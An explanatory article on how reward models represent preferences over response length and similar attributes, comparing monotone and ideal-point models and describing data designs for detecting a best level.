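# Ideal-Point and Monotone Models of Response Length and Other Attributes in Reward Learning

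## Attributes with a best level, and how rewards are learned from comparisons

In reward learning, a developer collects people's judgements of an AI model's responses and fits a score to them to guide further training. Monotone models and ideal-point models are two families of assumptions about how that score depends on a measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. In a monotone model, increasing the attribute always raises the score or always lowers it. In an ideal-point model, the score is highest when the attribute is at its best level and falls as the attribute moves away from that level in either direction.

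Suppose someone asks an AI model why the sky is blue. A five-word response ("Because air scatters blue light") is correct but doesn't explain why air scatters blue light in particular. An 80-word response can add that air scatters short wavelengths more strongly than long ones, and that the setting sun looks red for the same reason. A 900-word response also covers the history of the theory and the colour of the sky on Mars, so the person has to hunt for the answer. Most people would presumably pick the 80-word response over either of the others.

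Length is an attribute, meaning a quality of a response that can be placed on a scale, such as a word count or a person's rating. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences between AI responses, has a five-level scale for length that runs from succinct (1) to verbose (5). Annotators rate length relative to what the prompt asks for, so two responses with the same number of words can land at opposite ends of the scale. The middle level is not necessarily the one people like best.

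A person's liking is monotone in an attribute if it only rises or only falls along the scale. It is single-peaked if it rises to one best level and falls beyond it, and that level is the person's ideal point for the prompt. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of the psychologist who developed the ideal-point model, gives money and pain as natural monotone cases, and temperature and risk as cases where people normally prefer an intermediate level but differ over which. Single-peaked liking can fall faster on one side of the peak than on the other. For example, a response 50 words too short may annoy people far more than one 50 words too long. Monotone liking is a limiting case of single-peaked liking, with the peak at the end of the range or outside it. If every response on offer has between 5 and 60 words, a person whose ideal is 80 words looks exactly like a person who always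 wants more.

Why would liking have a single peak at all? Coombs's answer, as Tversky reports it, was that good things satiate while bad things escalate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *x* words bring a benefit of 0.8 ln *x* and cost 0.01*x* in reading effort. The net score is

$$r(x) = 0.8\ln x - 0.01x,$$

and its slope, 0.8/*x* − 0.01, reaches zero at *x* = 80. The three responses about the sky then score 1.24 (5 words), 2.71 (80 words) and −3.56 (900 words). The cost in this example does not even escalate. A constant price per word produces a peak as long as the benefit of each further word shrinks.

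Ratings of real AI output are less clear-cut. *tAIfa* (2025) collected ratings of messages of different lengths from an AI system that sends feedback to teams and their members. Medium-length messages were rated highest for individuals (mean rating 3.94) and long messages were rated highest for teams (3.97), while short messages were rated lowest for both. Length therefore looked single-peaked for individual messages and monotone for team messages. The evidence for the peak is weak, though, because the significance tests show only that length affects ratings, not that ratings drop between medium and long.

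A much larger dataset suggests that people differ in how much weight they give length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people. Length and some other features were associated with ratings at least as strongly as were text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. The median response had only 57 words, so a general preference for longer responses in such data would be compatible with a best length a little above that.

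### From comparisons to a reward

Developers can't observe the function *r* directly, so they estimate it. In the usual method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a developer first tunes a language model to follow instructions, then trains a reward model, which scores each response, and then uses the scores to select responses or to train the language model further.

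Rewards are learned mostly from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), developers rely on this format because relative judgements are often easier to get than calibrated scores, both from people and, increasingly, from AI evaluators. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

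To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>* are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With the scores above, the 80-word response leads the 5-word response by 2.71 − 1.24 = 1.47. Since σ(1.47) is about 0.81, the 80-word response should win about 81% of such comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to both scores leaves it unchanged, and equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

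To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training penalises the model by −ln σ(*r*<sub>winner</sub> − *r*<sub>loser</sub>). At the current scores, the penalty is 0.21 if the person chose the 80-word response and 1.68 if they chose the 5-word response. In the second case, the update raises the short response's score and lowers the other's. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at values that predict people's choices about as well as the model can.

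The formula does not fix how a score depends on length, but in practice it is easy to assume that the relationship is monotone. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the score a reward model should ideally approximate as a weighted sum of features. It warns that when most of the winning responses in a dataset share a feature such as high detail, training may raise the weight on detail everywhere, including for prompts where detail is irrelevant. A weighted sum with one fixed weight per attribute is monotone in every attribute. The same training procedure can also fit a peak. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty to train a scorer whose output is minus a squared distance from an ideal point.

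The shape of the reward function affects which response the user gets. In best-of-N selection, the simplest use of the scores, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the reward model has learned only that longer is better, then with N = 16 it always picks the longest of the sixteen responses, which on average is at the 94th percentile (16/17) of the lengths the language model produces for that prompt. A reward that peaks at 80 words would instead pick one of the responses near 80 words.

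Developers can check whether best-of-N selection pleases people without trusting the reward model's assumptions. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) treats the natural measure as the win rate, which is how often a best-of-N response beats an ordinary response from a reference model. It shows that one can define and estimate this rate without the Bradley-Terry model, provided the comparison data cover the relevant pairs.

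In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This changes which responses the model tends to write, whereas best-of-N only chooses among those it already writes. A monotone reward for length can therefore push responses to lengths that hardly appeared in the comparisons, where nobody checked the score against a person's judgement.

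### Two older traditions

Psychologists and political scientists studied best levels long before reward models existed. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, this work dates to the 1920s. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed a way to measure psychological values from comparative judgements, including judgements of things with no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or the leaning of an opinion. A year later, Thurstone's *Attitudes Can Be Measured* applied the idea to opinions about war. Two or three hundred people would sort written statements into eleven piles, from the most pacifist to the most militarist, leaving their own views aside. A statement's scale value was its median placement. Other people then ticked the statements they agreed with, and a person's score was the average scale value of those statements, so someone who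 ticked statements at 3, 4 and 5 scored 4. Thurstone expected a moderate pacifist to tick statements close to their own position and reject those too far from it on either side, including the ones that were too pacifist.

Rensis Likert's 1932 method did without the sorting. People rate how far they agree with each statement, say from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the ratings for statements that express the opposite attitude, then adds up the ratings. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (2018) attributes the decline of Thurstone's approach to the convenience of Likert's method. The sum only makes sense if a stronger attitude always brings more agreement, as a more able person is always more likely to solve a test item. Psychometricians call a model with that property a dominance model, a term from Coombs. Statements from the middle of the attitude scale don't fit this model,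 because people at both extremes reject them, so Likert's method leaves them out.

Coombs returned to closeness in the 1950s and applied it to preferences. In his model, people and options are points in a common space, and each person prefers the options nearer to their own point. If the space is a single scale, it can be pictured as a strip of paper, and folding the strip at a person's point puts the options in that person's order of preference. Coombs's unfolding technique uses many people's rankings to recover the scale they share. The model is informative because it rules out some rankings. Responses of 5, 80 and 900 words can be ranked in six orders, and four of them fit some ideal point. The two that put the 80-word response last fit none, because no point on a line is closer to both ends than to the middle. In reward learning, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) gives each person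 an ideal point in a learned space of responses and predicts that the person will prefer the nearer of two responses.

Political scientists developed much the same geometry by studying elections and parliaments. Harold Hotelling in 1929, Duncan Black in 1948 and Anthony Downs in 1957 built theories in which voters have positions on a line, usually from left to right, and support the option nearest to them. These preferences are single-peaked, which *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) defines to mean that the options lie along an axis, each voter has a favourite somewhere on it, and preference declines from there towards both extremes. For example, if current law sits at 2 and a bill at 6, legislators above 4 are closer to the bill and vote for it, while those below 4 vote against. The researcher sees only the votes and has to infer the legislators' positions and the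 dividing point. Someone who models responses usually has an easier job, because they can count the lengths of the two responses in a comparison.

### Two meanings of "ideal-point model"

The term "ideal point" does not have the same meaning in every literature. In reward learning and in voting, the modeller holds the person fixed and varies the thing judged, and preference peaks at some level of that thing. In psychometrics, the modeller holds a statement fixed and varies the person, and the peak is in the agreement curve, which gives the probability of agreeing as a function of the person's own position.

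Coombs's geometry derives both the peak in agreement and the peak in preference from one distance, which is probably why they share a name, but either can easily occur without the other. If people with different ideal lengths read a 300-word response and are asked whether they agree that it is too long, someone whose ideal is 50 words will almost certainly agree, someone whose ideal is 1,000 will not, and agreement will decline steadily in between. That is a dominance curve, even though each person has a single-peaked preference over length. Conversely, everyone may want as much accuracy as possible, yet the statement "I care about accuracy a little, but not much" will still draw its agreement from people in the middle, because those who care a great deal and those who do not care at all both reject it. So whether a questionnaire's agreement curves are peaked or steadily rising is no evidence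 of whether a reward should have a peak.

A developer who has to set a reward for length, warmth or caution faces several decisions, in roughly this order. It helps to know first what the Bradley-Terry model already commits a reward model to, since an ideal point may fit inside it. The developer then needs to check whether the judgements cover levels on both sides of a suspected optimum, and whether liking actually turns down there. If it does, psychometrics and political science both offer well-developed curves to choose from. A single best level for every prompt and every person is seldom plausible, so the developer also has to decide how much the ideal point may vary between them. Finally, in training, the developer can either take length out of the reward or reward the model for coming close to a target.

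## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about an attribute, and what it does not

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a single score for a given prompt, and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. (Log-odds are ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), so 0 means an even chance and 2 means a probability of 0.88.) Log-odds must therefore add. If people prefer B to A with log-odds 1.5 and C to B with log-odds 0.5, they must prefer C to A with log-odds 2. No set of scores fits people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Averaging over people with different ideal lengths can also break the additive rule, even if each person's choices follow it.

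Neither requirement involves length or any other attribute, so the scores can peak at 80 words, or rise or fall over the whole range of lengths.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a response that scores 4 for one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 for another (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). This doesn't affect where the best length is, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't move the peak.

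### The pair midpoint

The simplest score with a peak is the quadratic reward

$$r(x) = -\gamma\,(x-u)^2,$$

where *x* is the response's level of the attribute, *u* is the ideal point and γ > 0 sets how fast the score falls away from it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring response *i* to response *j* are

$$r_i - r_j = \gamma\left[(x_j-u)^2-(x_i-u)^2\right] = 2\gamma\,(x_i-x_j)(u-m), \qquad m=\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}.$$

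The second step uses the difference of two squares, and *m* is the pair midpoint, the level halfway between the two responses. If *i* is the longer response, *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>* is positive, so people prefer the longer response when the midpoint is below the ideal and the shorter one when it is above. If the midpoint is exactly at the ideal, both responses are equally likely to be chosen, however much their lengths differ.

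For a linear reward, *r*(*x*) = β*x*, the log-odds are β(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*). The quadratic reward behaves like a linear one whose slope, 2γ(*u* − *m*), varies from pair to pair and changes sign when the pair's midpoint *m* crosses the ideal point *u*.

For example, suppose everyone's ideal is 200 words and γ = 0.5. If we measure length in doublings from 50 words, then 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the ideal is at 2. On this scale, the midpoint of 100 and 200 words is about 141 words, not 150. For 50 words against 100, the midpoint is 0.5, the log-odds for the longer response are 2 × 0.5 × 1 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.5, and the longer response wins 82% of the time. The table gives the results for the other pairs and the predictions of a linear reward fitted to only the first two rows.

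| Pair (words) | Midpoint (words) | True log-odds for the longer | Longer wins | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against 100 | 71 | 1.5 | 82% | 72% |
| 100 against 200 | 141 | 0.5 | 62% | 72% |
| 200 against 400 | 283 | −0.5 | 38% | 72% |
| 400 against 800 | 566 | −1.5 | 18% | 72% |
| 200 against 800 | 400 | −2.0 | 12% | 87% |

The linear column comes from a fit to equal numbers of 50-against-100-word and 100-against-200-word pairs, in which the longer response wins 72% of the time overall. Every pair spans one doubling of length, so the best-fitting slope is the β for which σ(β) = 0.72, which is about 0.94 per doubling. Going from 200 to 800 words takes two doublings, so the fitted reward predicts that an 800-word response beats a 200-word one with probability σ(1.89) = 0.87, while the true probability is 0.12.

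The developer would have little warning of this. The linear reward and the true one favour the same response in both kinds of pair in the data, so they have the same accuracy, 72%. Accuracy, the usual way to evaluate a reward model, therefore doesn't reveal the problem. The average training penalty differs only slightly (0.593 for the linear reward and 0.569 for the true one).

Now suppose the data consist of equal numbers of 100-against-200 and 200-against-400 pairs. The longer response wins 62% of the first kind and 38% of the second, or half overall, and the best linear slope is zero. People care about length as much as before, but the pairs are spread evenly around their ideal. A developer who saw only the slope could easily conclude that people don't care about length.

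So the length coefficient of a linear fit depends on which pairs people compared as well as on what they like. The same people with the same ideal length can produce a slope of 0.94, zero or −0.94.

Adding an *x*² term to the linear model lets it represent an ideal point. The quadratic reward expands to 2γ*ux* − γ*x*² plus a constant that cancels in every comparison, so it is a weighted sum of *x* and *x*². The ideal point is minus the weight on *x* divided by twice the weight on *x*². In the example, the weights are 2 and −0.5, so the ideal point is −2/(2 × −0.5) = 2, or 200 words. The Bradley-Terry formula and the training penalty stay the same.

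### Fixed weights on attribute scores

In practice, monotonicity mostly comes from choices developers make around the Bradley-Terry model. The most visible is to score a response on several attributes and add the scores with fixed weights.

The HelpSteer datasets, which Nvidia built to train and steer language models, illustrate this because they include length as an attribute. For the first, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the verbosity scale, 0 means succinct, 1 pretty short, 2 average length, 3 moderately long and 4 verbose. As in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the levels are relative to what the prompt asks for. HelpSteer2 kept the scale and had at least three annotators rate each of its 21,362 responses.

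One example in the HelpSteer2 annotation guidelines has a yes-or-no prompt about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness. The same answer in a full sentence gets 2 for verbosity and only 3 for helpfulness. The best verbosity level for that prompt seems to be at the bottom of the scale, even though the guidelines describe 2 as adequate for a full response.

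Developers combine the five attribute scores into one by choosing weights, and they have given verbosity negative, zero and positive weights. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, and searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The best weight for verbosity was negative in both searches. To train language models, the same team used a score that omits verbosity and complexity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, used HelpSteer2 to train a reward model whose multi-attribute score is the plain average of the five, which gives verbosity a positive weight.

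| Attribute | 70B model on RewardBench | 340B model on RewardBench | Score for training language models | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.2 |

(The paper prints the 340B model's weight on helpfulness as "0, 3", which is almost certainly a slip for 0.3.)

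With a weight of −0.4, a response at verbosity 0 scores 1.6 points higher than an otherwise equal response at verbosity 4, and 0.8 points higher than one of average length. These differences are the same whether the prompt is a yes-or-no question or a request for a detailed plan. To make up the 1.6 points through correctness alone, the verbose response would have to be two levels more correct.

Verbosity has a slightly positive correlation with helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 ratings (0.06), so the negative weight does not show that people dislike length. The weight applies with helpfulness and the other attributes held fixed, and the helpfulness ratings already include much of what annotators thought about length. The weight also comes from a search on one benchmark. By the midpoint identity, such a search will give a negative weight if most of the pairs lie above the ideal length and a positive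 weight if most lie below it.

Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that a fixed sign lowers accuracy on some comparisons. They tested nine reward models on RM-Bench, which has an easy set, where the better response is detailed and the worse one concise, and a hard set, where this is reversed. Nvidia's 340B model, the one with the −0.33 weight, had the highest accuracy on the hard set (56.1%) and the lowest on the easy set (81.0%). A penalty on verbosity would produce this pattern, and they offer it as the explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the nine models differ in size, training data and much else. RM-Bench is also designed to test whether a reward model can ignore style, so a weight of zero might do as well on it as a reward that peaks at some level of verbosity.

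Leaving verbosity out may be a better choice than it looks. A score made of helpfulness, correctness and coherence has no length term, but it can still peak at an intermediate length, because annotators give lower helpfulness ratings to responses that are too short or too long for the prompt. When Wang and colleagues used this score for reinforcement learning, the average response length on a standard set of test questions barely changed, going from 1,514 characters to 1,497, though the run was short (64 steps) and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

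Linear regression also gives each attribute a fixed weight. Wang and colleagues regressed helpfulness on the other four attributes in the first HelpSteer dataset and reported that all four contribute significantly and together explain 73.0% of the variance. This gives little support to a linear model of verbosity, because correctness alone, which has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, explains 72.7%. Coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only about 0.3 percentage points. With 37,120 ratings, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant, and a regression without a squared term could not have shown whether helpfulness peaks at some level of verbosity.

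### Direction labels

Developers who don't use weights often choose a direction for each attribute instead, either up or down. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) change a language model's internal activations while it writes to shift several attributes at once. On HelpSteer prompts, they try to raise helpfulness and coherence and lower verbosity, although they note that verbosity is a descriptive length scale and not a quality score. When an AI judge rated the responses on the HelpSteer scales, mean verbosity fell from 2.71 to 2.50, while helpfulness stayed at 3.47.

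"Down" was a sensible instruction for that language model because its responses started well above 2. It would be a poor instruction for a model that starts at 1, or for the same model if strong steering pushed its responses below 2. An arrow is correct only while the responses stay on one side of the ideal, and the label doesn't specify which side that is or how far away the ideal is.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (September 2026), Tsoi and Dönmez trained Llama-2-7B in both directions, toward longer responses and toward shorter ones. They used pairs of HelpSteer responses in which one was more helpful, and added a second objective through a reward model for verbosity. A weight *w* sets how much helpfulness counts relative to verbosity, and flipping a sign changes the second objective from "longer" to "shorter".

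Before training, they counted how often the two objectives favour different responses in the same pair. This happened in 22.6% of pairs when the second objective was "longer" and in 77.4% when it was "shorter". The two figures add up to 100% because the count leaves out ties. So when two HelpSteer responses differed on both ratings, the more verbose one was also more helpful about 77% of the time. A developer who saw only this number would presumably train for more verbosity.

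But training for more verbosity mostly failed to help. Verbosity rose at every weight, while helpfulness improved only at *w* = 0.9, the setting where verbosity counts least. Training for less verbosity didn't improve both objectives at any weight. (With a shorter limit on the length of the training examples, it did so at *w* = 0.4 only.)

This is roughly what one would expect if the starting model already wrote responses of about the best length, so that training it to write longer or shorter ones would move it past that length. But most of the trained models also produced much longer and more repetitive text than the starting model, and repetition alone could reduce helpfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez checked this by generating the responses again with controls on repetition. Across the HelpSteer settings, the responses became about half as long and their scores barely changed, which is hard to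 reconcile with a sharp peak. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the helpfulness scores come from a reward model rather than people. The study is therefore good evidence that a favourable count in the data doesn't guarantee a favourable result from training, but weak evidence for a peak.

A direction alone is useful when users control the attribute themselves, which is what Tsoi and Dönmez want to allow. Someone who finds the current responses too long can ask for shorter ones without knowing their ideal length, and stop when the length suits them. During reward model training, no user is watching to make that judgment.

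### Data from one side of the ideal

A developer who uses no weights or arrows can still end up with a monotone reward if the training data lie on one side of the ideal. The two HelpSteer datasets may be an example. In the first, responses were on the short side, averaging 497 characters and a verbosity of 1.53, and the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26. The responses in HelpSteer2, which were written by stronger language models, averaged 1,493 characters and a verbosity of 2.00, and the correlation dropped to 0.06.

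Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in correlation as meaning that verbosity influenced annotators less. By the midpoint identity, the drop could also have occurred because the annotators' taste stayed the same and the responses moved closer to their ideal verbosity. Using the published standard deviations, the correlations correspond to slopes of about 0.27 and 0.10 points of helpfulness per level of verbosity. If helpfulness were quadratic in verbosity and the ratings were spread symmetrically around their means, a single peak at a verbosity of about 2.3 would give both slopes.

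This calculation is weak evidence. Some quadratic will fit any two different slopes, so the fit doesn't test the idea. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and annotation procedures. But the calculation does show that a falling correlation could mean either that people care less about length or that the responses are now about the right length. These two readings have opposite implications for making responses even longer.

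The same team's work on generating text also hints that requesting maximum verbosity works while responses are short but not once they get longer. In both papers, the team trained language models to write responses at requested attribute levels. In 2023, Wang and colleagues requested a verbosity of 4, the maximum. Their model wrote about 1,190 characters per response, against 600 for a version trained without attribute labels, and it scored higher on the test questions (7.54 against 6.29 out of 10), although the requests for high correctness and helpfulness must account for some of that. In 2024, with the longer HelpSteer2 responses as training data, they found that requesting 2 for both verbosity and complexity gave better results than requesting 4, but they don't report the numbers.

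### Why assume monotonicity on purpose

Monotonicity can also be a deliberate assumption, and Kitch and Shah (2026) make a good case for it in *Learning What Evaluators Value*. Their method estimates how evaluators turn ratings of separate criteria into an overall score, such as how reviewers of a scientific paper combine its soundness, presentation and contribution. They assume only that the overall score never falls when one criterion rises and the others stay the same.

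People often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. For example, a more novel paper shouldn't be less likely to be accepted, all else being equal, but nobody can say in advance how much an increase in novelty score from 3 to 4 changes its chance of acceptance.

Another reason is that evaluators' preferences are often monotone but not linear. For example, an evaluator may reject every paper below some threshold of soundness, or care about novelty only if the paper is also sound. Kitch and Shah cite a study of preferences about kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. They also prove that for some monotone preferences, any linear model's error is within a constant factor of the error from random guessing. Allowing curved effects for each criterion and interactions between criteria does not remove the problem.

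Finally, assumptions reduce the amount of data needed. Five levels of one attribute can be ranked in 120 ways without ties. Only 16 of these rankings are single-peaked, and only one always puts the higher level above the lower one, so a developer who is justified in assuming the direction has much less to learn. The reduction grows quickly with more attributes. HelpSteer's five attributes with five levels each make 3,125 combinations. HelpSteer2 has an average of about seven responses per combination, and they are not evenly spread.

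An ideal point is also hard to estimate from narrow data. Suppose all the pairs compare 100 words with 200, and the longer response wins with log-odds of 0.5. An ideal of 200 words with γ = 0.5 fits perfectly, but so does an ideal of 800 words with γ = 0.1, since 2 × 0.1 × (4 − 1.5) is also 0.5. More comparisons of this kind cannot distinguish the two. A monotone model has only one slope, which can be estimated from these pairs. The developer needs nothing more as long as every response they care about has between 100 and 200 words.

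Kitch and Shah's method aims to combine the strengths of both kinds of monotone model. It fits a curve of any non-decreasing shape, penalizes departures from a linear model, and uses held-out data to set the strength of the penalty. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, its reducible error (the part a better model could remove) was up to 69% lower than that of linear regression, though the improvement was modest relative to the noise in the ratings.

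Whether this carries over to length depends on the rating scale. Soundness and contribution are evaluations, so a high rating already means that the reviewer thinks well of the paper in that respect. Correctness and coherence in HelpSteer are also evaluations. Verbosity and complexity are descriptions, so the argument that the direction is known in advance doesn't apply to them.

A flexible monotone curve distorts a descriptive attribute with a peak less than a straight line does, but it still loses the peak. Suppose the true scores at verbosity levels 0 to 4 are −2, −0.5, 0, −0.5 and −2, and all levels are equally common. The best non-decreasing fit (by least squares) gives −2 to level 0 and −0.75 to each of the other four. This fit correctly scores the tersest responses low, but it gives a response of ideal length the same score as a rambling one, so any small flaw elsewhere in the score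 determines which ranks higher.

A monotone model is fine if annotators rate how well the length of a response suits the prompt, instead of how long the response is, because a higher rating is then better by construction. However, the developer can no longer tell from a low rating whether the response was too short or too long, and a reward model has to learn from the text what length suits each prompt.

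### Can a neural reward model find the peak by itself?

Most reward models are large neural networks that score the text itself and can represent practically any relationship between length and score. Accordingly, FiMi-RM, a method for removing length bias, fits a nonlinear curve to the effect of length on a trained reward model's scores. So it is reasonable to ask whether anyone needs to specify an ideal point.

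The reply is a good one where the comparisons cover both sides of the ideal. If the data in the earlier example include plenty of all four kinds of neighbouring pair, the scores at 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words will settle near 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, up to a constant, even though no one specified a peak. This requires enough judgements to outweigh the noise, and coverage for each kind of prompt. A network trained on long and short answers only to factual questions won't necessarily learn the best length for a cover letter.

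A flexible network does not help outside the range of the data. Suppose the comparisons again include only 50 against 100 words and 100 against 200. The network can match them perfectly with scores of 0, 1.5 and 2. The training penalty is then at its minimum, whatever the network outputs for 800 words. If the score keeps rising by 0.5 per doubling, as it did from 100 to 200 words, 800 words gets a score of 3 and beats 200 with probability 0.73. If each doubling instead adds a third of what the previous one added, the probability is 0.56. If the score follows the quadratic, it is 0.12. All three curves fit the data equally well. The data show that the benefit of extra length is shrinking up to 200 words, but not whether it then shrinks towards zero or turns negative.

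Which continuation a real reward model learns is an empirical question, and the answer is hard to predict because the network takes text as input, not a word count. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, on one collection of comparisons. They then used it for reinforcement learning on prompts from a different collection. As training went on, the responses became more complex and verbose, and less helpful, correct and coherent. A larger reward model, used as a stand-in for human judgement, did not rate the resulting responses as high-quality.

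That is how a learned preference for length and elaboration would look outside the data that produced it. Three details limit this conclusion. The attribute scores come from the reward model that Zhang and colleagues propose as an alternative, not from people. The reinforcement learning omitted the penalty for drifting from the starting model that most developers would include. When Zhang and colleagues built the ordinary reward model on a stronger language model with 7 billion parameters, they saw no clear sign of the problem. Better networks may extrapolate better, at least over the distance this experiment covered.

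A reward model with a quadratic term still has to extrapolate, and it can do so wrongly. Fitted to the pairs up to 200 words, it puts the peak at exactly 200, which is correct in this example only because the example assumes a quadratic. If people's liking levels off instead, the model will penalise 800-word responses that people would have been happy with. In training, however, a reward that wrongly peaks at 200 words keeps the language model near lengths that people have judged, whereas one that wrongly keeps rising pushes it out of that range, where only new judgements would reveal the mistake.

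## Collecting data and testing whether an attribute has an optimum

To test whether preference for length peaks and then declines, a developer needs pairs of responses whose midpoints fall on both sides of any plausible optimum, because each comparison only indicates whether the ideal length is above or below the pair's midpoint. If the best length for some kind of prompt could be anywhere from 100 to 400 words, pairs of 50 and 100 words (geometric midpoint 71) and of 400 and 800 words (midpoint 566) cover both sides. Pairs of 100 and 400 words are much less useful because their midpoint is 200 words, and an even split could mean either that 200 is ideal or that nobody cares about length.

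Pairs with a wide gap in length need fewer judgements to detect a downturn. In the earlier example (ideal 200 words, γ = 0.5, length in doublings), a 200-word response beats a 400-word one 62% of the time. A 141-word response beats a 566-word one 73% of the time, although both pairs have the same midpoint, 283 words. For an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 50% at the 5% significance level, the developer needs about 130 judgements of the narrow pair but only about 35 of the wide one. However, if liking falls faster above the ideal than below it, people may choose the shorter response of a wide pair even when the midpoint is below the ideal. Narrow pairs are therefore better for locating the downturn.

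The content should stay as constant as possible while the length varies, but ordinary data rarely come close to this. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with pairwise preferences for assessing quality, the response built to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the human comparisons. People chose the better response 66.9% of the time, but we can't tell from these choices whether quality or length attracted them.

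*JudgmentBench* therefore added a length inversion. A language model wrote new responses, within 2% of a requested word count, to reverse the length difference, and the same people judged the pairs again. This design suits the midpoint identity because, if two responses exchange lengths exactly, their midpoint stays the same and only the sign of the length difference changes. Suppose the better response wins 75% of the time when it is longer and 55% when it is shorter (invented numbers). The log-odds are 1.10 and 0.20. Half their sum, 0.65, is the contribution of quality, and half their difference, 0.45, is the contribution of length. Because the length contribution is positive, the midpoint is below the ideal. Repeating the inversion at higher midpoints would show whether the length contribution turns negative.

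The calculation assumes that a response keeps its quality when its length changes, but a model that has to halve a response usually drops some of its content. *JudgmentBench* cautions that the inversion does not separate length bias from substance. One remedy is to fix the points that every version must make and vary only the wording, which measures people's taste for wordiness. To measure their taste for detail, the developer would vary the number of points instead. The two optima can easily differ, since someone may want more points and fewer words on each.

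If people who like long responses judge the pairs of short responses, and people who like short responses judge the pairs of long ones, the combined data will show a peak that no individual's preferences have. Assigning pairs to people at random prevents this.

### Four kinds of question

The most common question to ask raters is which of two responses is better. This matches how most reward models learn, and people can answer without being aware of length. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, length was the feature most strongly associated with the rating, although the survey of what people valued had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. A developer who only asked people which qualities they valued could have missed length entirely. However, each comparison requires reading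 two responses and yields only one binary answer, and any difference in quality can hide the effect of length on that answer.

Asking people to rate each response separately produces a curve of average rating against length, with no need to think about midpoints. But people and AI judges differ in how they use rating scales. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 medical questions and then score and rank one another's answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point range than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. If strict raters happen to see the long responses, a simple average will show a false downturn. Comparing ratings only within the same person and prompt removes most of this problem.

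Food researchers use just-about-right scales to measure attributes that have a best level. A person tastes a drink and says whether it is much too sweet, too sweet, just about right, not sweet enough or not nearly sweet enough. The same scale works for response length. A rating of one response shows whether the person's ideal is longer or shorter than that response, whereas a comparison of two responses shows only which side of their midpoint the ideal is on. If 45% of people call a 100-word response too short and 10% call it too long, while at 400 words the shares are 8% and 50%, a typical person's ideal is the length between 100 and 400 words at which the two shares are equal.

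Averaging the answers can mislead. If 40% of people say "too short" and 40% say "too long", the average is "about right", although only 20% gave that answer. So food researchers usually report both shares and combine them with a rating of overall liking. If people who find a response about right give it 4.2 out of 5 and people who find it too long give it 3.3, the penalty for excess length is 0.9 points. If the second group also gave it 4.2, they would have noticed the length without minding it much.

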